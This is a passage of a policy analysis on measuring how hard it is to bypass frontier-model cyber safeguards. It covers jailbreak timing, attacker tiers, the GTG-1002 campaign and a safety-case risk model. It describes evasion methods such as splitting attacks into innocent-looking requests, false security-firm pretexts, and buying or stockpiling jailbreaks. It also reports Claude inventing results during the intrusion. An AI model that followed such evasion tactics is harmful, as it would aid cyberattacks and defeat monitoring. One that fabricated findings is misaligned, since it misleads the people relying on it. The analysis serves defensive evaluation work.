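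If splitting an attack into individually permitted requests works well in cyber, a count of universal jailbreaks will miss an important weakness, because a developer could block every known universal jailbreak and still help the attacker. Classifiers that check single exchanges would be little use against splitting, so the developer would have to rely on account monitoring.

### Evidence that would decide the question

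To test this directly, a tester would give four groups of similar teams the same long cyber tasks and the same number of hours, with all safeguards and account bans switched on. The first group would get one universal jailbreak, and the second would get a set of narrow ones. The third would get no jailbreak and would have to split the work, and the fourth would have only a weaker open-weight model. The tester would count completed tasks, as OpenAI does with CyberGym, and the hours and accounts each team used.

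Suppose the teams with a universal jailbreak completed 40 of 100 tasks and those with the open-weight model completed 5. If the teams that used narrow jailbreaks or split up the work completed 8, OpenAI would be right to prioritize breadth. If they completed 35, developers should spend much more of their effort on narrow jailbreaks and on detecting patterns across requests. The test would need some tasks that require carrying out a whole attack and others that require only finding a new flaw, because breadth may matter for only one of the two.

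OpenAI could provide two figures without running such a test. It could measure how many turns of a long attack its safeguards block when the attacker uses no jailbreak, which would show whether an attacker could realistically find a separate bypass for each blocked turn. It could also report how often its monitor misses every harmful step in an attack, instead of how often it misses a single example. If the monitor misses 19.4% of single steps but only 1% of three-step attacks, its misses are close to independent. If it misses 15% of those attacks, the techniques that hide one step usually hide the rest, and they should be among the first that OpenAI blocks, even if they work in only one area of hacking.

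## What expert red-teaming shows about criminals and state-backed attackers

Most published bypass times come from expert testers, but safeguards exist to stop criminals and hostile governments. AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, but a beginner working alone may need far longer and an intelligence service may need less. The six hours also cover only the search for a bypass, and a real attacker then has to keep the bypass working and an account open until the attack is finished.

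### Attackers from novices to leading states

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC). Each level roughly describes the resources one operation could use.

| Level | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic work by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
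| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND wrote the scale to rank attackers trying to steal an AI model, but it also works for misuse because it describes what attackers have, whatever their goal. Some attackers fall between levels. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Such a person could have more money than an OC2 professional but less skill than an OC1 amateur.

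The mid-tier states, cyber-terrorist groups and criminal operations that worry OpenAI most are probably around OC3 and OC4. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily remove their limits in skill, staff time, hardware and money, because the model's gains are broad but shallow and help most against poorly protected targets. In OpenAI's tests on well-protected software, GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws but was not good enough at choosing which ones to pursue and turn into full exploits.

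An expert team could supply that judgement, so a jailbroken GPT-5.6 might be more useful to a state than to a novice against a well-protected target. This may be less true of Astra, because OpenAI's Critical rating means a model can do much of that work without human guidance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the rules that the Forum's member developers use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of the rules concern help for people with little skill, and they generally don't discuss skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but it accepts that they could do great harm.

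### How testers differ from attackers

In the last column of this table, "too low" means an attacker would need more hours than the tester did, and "too high" means an attacker would need fewer.

| Factor | Difference | A tester's hours, as an estimate of an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Expert testers know earlier safeguards well; few novices do, but a state can train specialists | Too low for a novice, about right for a strong state team |
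| Time | Tests usually end after weeks; a state can continue for months | About right if the tester succeeds; a failed test doesn't cover the later months |
| Staff | A state can put many people on the search at once | About right in total, too high in days |
| Money | Attackers can buy a bypass or pay for automated searches | Too high |
| Inside information | Testers may see why the safeguards stopped an answer | Too low |
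| Fear of bans | A blocked request costs an authorised tester little | Too low |
| Number of accounts | Attackers have to replace the accounts they lose | Too low |
| Choice of target | Testers work on the model they are given; attackers can pick the weakest one that is good enough | Too high |
| Freedom to wait | Attackers can wait for someone else to publish a bypass | Too high |

In the tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI and four private organisations see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI says this helped them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. Without those verdicts, an outside attacker has to guess which safeguard stopped an answer, and each wrong guess leaves more evidence against the account.

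Attackers with patience or money can get jailbreaks from other people. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people look for jailbreaks after a model's release than before it, and that these people may share what they find even if they have no wish to misuse it. An attacker can wait for them to do so instead of searching. Attackers may also be able to buy jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that researchers may turn to black markets if companies offer no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak.

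Testers report the bypasses they find, and developers then fix them. A state has no duty to report its bypasses, so it could build up a secret stock over several months and use one only when an operation needs it. A tester's hours may then be a fair estimate of the effort behind each bypass, but the state would get much more use out of it than the tester does.

Nobody has measured most of these differences, so testers can't correct for them precisely, but they can at least choose to overestimate attackers rather than underestimate them. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people who are better at evading safeguards than the expected attackers, and giving them at least the same resources and information. The developer should pay testers for success, make sure they own no shares in the company and replace contractors who do much worse than the rest. Testers can also start with the easiest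 requests, whereas a real attacker has to make them in the order the attack requires.

If a developer follows this advice, novices will probably need at least as many hours as the testers did. The same test doesn't set a minimum time for a leading state, because no developer can hire a team with an intelligence service's staff and powers. Testers also can't legally use some methods, such as stealing a stranger's account, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save.

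### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented misuse of a frontier model by a state-backed group is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) says the company made this attribution with "high confidence". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the attackers broke into a handful of them.

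The group built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software with Claude. After an operator entered a target, the system divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to several copies of the model. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators mainly approved the major steps, such as moving from mapping a network to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes.

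Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on requests that came too fast for people to have made by hand. People still chose the targets and decided what to steal. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic eventually detected the activity because of its length and intensity. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began working on systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

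Outsiders can't check much of this account. Anthropic's report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking machines, that other security teams could look for. Some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Anthropic benefits from making its models sound capable, but it also admitted that its product had helped foreign spies and had invented results for them, which makes the basic story more believable. The attribution and the 80% to 90% estimate still depend on Anthropic's word.

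In this case, the group used a false story to get past the model's refusal training. Checks on individual requests had little to detect because the harm came from combining the requests, a weakness Brown and colleagues also found in their experiments with split requests. Monitoring activity over time was the only safeguard that caught the group, though not soon enough to prevent every break-in. A tester who stopped at the first forbidden answer would have learned nothing about that monitoring.

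Anthropic doesn't say how long the state-backed operators took to get past Claude's refusals, how many accounts they used, or how long they had been active before it noticed them, so nobody can compare their effort with a tester's. The safeguards have also changed a great deal since then.

### Misuse in 2026 and the cases nobody caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The criminal cases include breaches by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop lists these breaches alongside a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry". CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state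 hackers once had over lone criminals.

If that is right, skill is now a poor way to sort attackers, and a scale like RAND's should give more weight to money, staff and patience. A separate Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 supports this view. It found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning the ability to make models and tools work together, rather than in technical skill. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Red teams of skilled prompt writers may therefore also need people who are good at building automated systems, as GTG-1002's operators were.

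In an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic says the cases it describes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but they include only people Anthropic caught.

Banned accounts can give a misleading picture of who the attackers are. If a developer faced 900 clumsy attackers and 100 careful ones, and caught 80% of the clumsy ones but only 20% of the careful ones, it would ban 720 clumsy attackers and 20 careful ones. Careful attackers would be 10% of all attackers but less than 3% of those banned, and the developer might conclude that they were hardly a problem.

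Investigators who help companies after break-ins could help check how often an AI company catches attackers who use its model. If they found 20 intrusions in which attackers had used the model, and the AI company had already banned the accounts behind 15 of them, its detection rate for such intrusions would be about 75%. The rate would probably be lower for intrusions that victims never noticed. This comparison would also help answer complaints like that of an X user, quoted in The National (2026), that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims.

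Crime statistics are a rougher check. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a rise in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. Another group's phishing count fell sharply after a service that gave away web addresses shut down, so cheap addresses may have mattered more to phishers than help with writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that attackers adopt AI only if it lowers their costs, helps them attack more targets, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection.

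A jailbreak that meets none of those conditions may lead to little misuse, even if it is easy to find. But the evidence comes from a time when criminals mostly used chatbots for advice and text, so it applies less to a model that can carry out most of an intrusion.

### Whether ten hours of bypass work is trivial

One argument against relying on safeguards is that ten hours of bypass work is negligible for a serious attacker. Ten people working full-time for six months put in about 10,400 hours, so ten hours would be 0.1% of their effort. Even a much harder bypass would take a small share. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. Three weeks of full-time work is 120 hours, or about 1.2% of the operation.

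This calculation assumes the team has to find a bypass only once. If the developer blocked the team's bypass every week and each replacement took ten hours, the team would spend 260 hours over the six months, or 2.5% of its time. If the developer blocked it every day, the team would spend about 1,820 hours, or 17.5%.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Finding one that attackers keep secret is harder. A team that uses its jailbreak sparingly might keep it for months, whereas one that sends thousands of requests could lose it within days. Searching for a jailbreak can also give the attackers away, because they may have to send many blocked requests before one works.

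Account bans add to the cost, but possibly not by much. Gleave considers bans weak for now because people can buy accounts cheaply from resellers. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open Claude accounts, yet he says everyone he knows there has one.

Gleave would require a minimum deposit for each new account, which would make banned accounts more expensive to replace without forcing users to prove who they are. If users forfeited a $500 deposit when banned, an attacker who lost 100 accounts would lose $50,000. That is more than Clymer and colleagues' novice has, but very little for a state.

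Some attackers may not need an account with the developer, because they can use another company's app that sends all its customers' requests through one business account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. If a company doesn't attach these identifiers, OpenAI will find it much harder to tell one customer from another.

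A developer's ban rate is a poor measure of its safeguards by itself. If a developer bans 95% of abusive accounts, but only after the attackers have finished, it has prevented very little harm. Developers should measure how much harmful work an attacker completes before the ban, and how much time and money the attacker needs to replace the account.

Interruptions can also set attackers back by more than the hours they spend on a new bypass. If the model stops helping halfway through an intrusion, they may have to finish without it or risk discovery while they look for another way in. A bypass that makes the model less accurate also adds to the errors it already makes, so attackers have more results to check.

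The strongest reply to the ten-hour argument is that most attackers are not large, well-funded teams. An amateur with a free week has about 40 hours, so a ten-hour bypass would take a quarter of that time, and many amateurs would give up. But a state may do far more damage with one attack than an amateur could. The Frontier Model Forum calls it an open question how to weigh a little help for many novices against a lot of help for one capable group.

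### Open-weight models as the alternative

Attackers who find a closed model's safeguards too much trouble can download an open-weight model instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder adds that the open models cost much less to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open model's safeguards. When attackers run their own copy of a model, its developer cannot ban them or patch that copy.

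UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and didn't need a jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. When models improve this quickly, one that is a few months behind can be much less capable.

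If the gap stays at four to seven months, safeguards on a closed model mostly delay an attacker's access to its abilities. *T* (what the attacker can do with the best alternative) reaches *U* (what the unguarded model would allow) within about half a year, and after that even a perfect safeguard on the older model prevents very little.

The delay helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws that a frontier model can find. A company that installs patches within two weeks would have most of them in place before attackers had an equally capable open model. Gleave points out that some hospitals take more than a year, so the delay alone wouldn't protect them.

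An open-weight model also keeps attackers' requests out of a developer's logs, and some states may accept a weaker model for that reason. GTG-1002 used Claude anyway, perhaps because its operators thought the better model was worth the risk or didn't expect Anthropic to notice.

### Turning effort into attacks prevented

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at AISI, wrote an example for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. Their example uses the effort needed to get around the safeguards to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

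The developer has testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work. It measures bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals, based on a separate team's estimate of how long it takes to get a new account.

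Experts then estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unguarded version. The safeguards slow the attacker down:

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, *Q* is how many an attacker would make per hour without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading the safeguards to get *r* answers. The equation means that the attacker makes the same progress as with an unguarded model, but *E*(*r*) hours later. The yearly risk is

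risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. Subtracting the risk without the model from the risk with the guarded model gives the harm that the model still adds.

The following simplified example uses invented figures. It adds state teams to Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which covers only novices. In this example, each attack needs 100 hours of useful work with the model.

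| | Novice | State team |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to find each bypass | 60 | 10 |
| Useful hours before the developer blocks it | 20 | 50 |
| Useful hours before each ban | 10 | 25 |
| Hours to replace an account | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hours spent evading safeguards | (5 × 60) + (10 × 2) = 320 | (2 × 10) + (4 × 0.5) = 22 |
| Total hours for the attack | 420 | 122 |

The next step is to work out how many attackers would keep going that long. With the best alternative here, an open-weight model, the same attack takes a novice 600 hours and a state team 300.

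| | Novices | State teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share willing to spend 100 hours (unguarded model) | 40% | 100% |
| Share willing to spend the total above (guarded model) | 5% | 100% |
| Share willing to use the alternative | 2% | 90% |
| Chance of success for those who finish | 10% | 50% |
| Successes with the unguarded model | 40 | 5 |
| Successes with the guarded model | 5 | 5 |
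| Successes with only the alternative | 2 | 4.5 |

Of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the safeguards prevent 35 of the novices' 40 and none of the states' five. If each state attack did 100 times as much damage as a novice's, the safeguards would prevent most of the attacks but only about 6% of the total damage.

Faster repairs could change the result for states. If the developer blocked each bypass after 5 useful hours instead of 50, the state team would need 20 bypasses and 302 hours in all, and would do slightly better with the open-weight model. Making each bypass take 100 hours to find instead of 10 would have the same effect, because the total depends on the ratio of search time to useful hours. Developers and testers have published several estimates of how long bypasses take to find, but almost nothing about how many useful hours they provide.

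If someone always posted a new jailbreak publicly as soon as the old one stopped working, novices would spend no time searching, and their total time would fall from 420 hours to 120. They would then be about as fast as the state team, and their successes would rise from 5 towards 40. Clymer and colleagues treat each attempt as independent, so the developer in their example has to keep testing after release and include jailbreaks that people share or sell.

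Clymer and colleagues also give the developer a month to respond if the estimated risk rises. In one simulation, they assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to cross the limit. A month was fast enough because novices needed a long time to complete an attack. It could be much too slow for cyberattacks, since Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw in GTG-1002's example. They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests or can act quickly, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

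For cyberattacks, the published evidence on those inputs has large gaps.

| Input | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to find a bypass | AISI's timings | Timings for novices, and for experts without inside information |
| Useful hours before a repair | Developers' accounts of fixing reported jailbreaks | How long a secret bypass lasts |
| Useful hours before a ban | Anthropic's 832 banned accounts | How many abusive accounts escape |
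| Cost of replacing an account | Gleave's comments on resellers | Typical prices and delays |
| Number of attempts and time attackers will spend | Experts' estimates | Observations of real attackers, including those who give up |
| Hours needed with the best alternative | AISI's gap of four to seven months | The same attack timed with open and closed models |

A developer could measure how long a secret bypass lasts without waiting for a real attack. It could give a bypass to several authorised teams and have them work on long hacking tasks in the live product, against machines it owns. It would not warn the staff who monitor misuse. Some teams should work as fast as they can, and others should try to stay unnoticed. The developer would record how many useful hours each team got before a block or a ban, and count any team still working at the end as having lasted at least that long.
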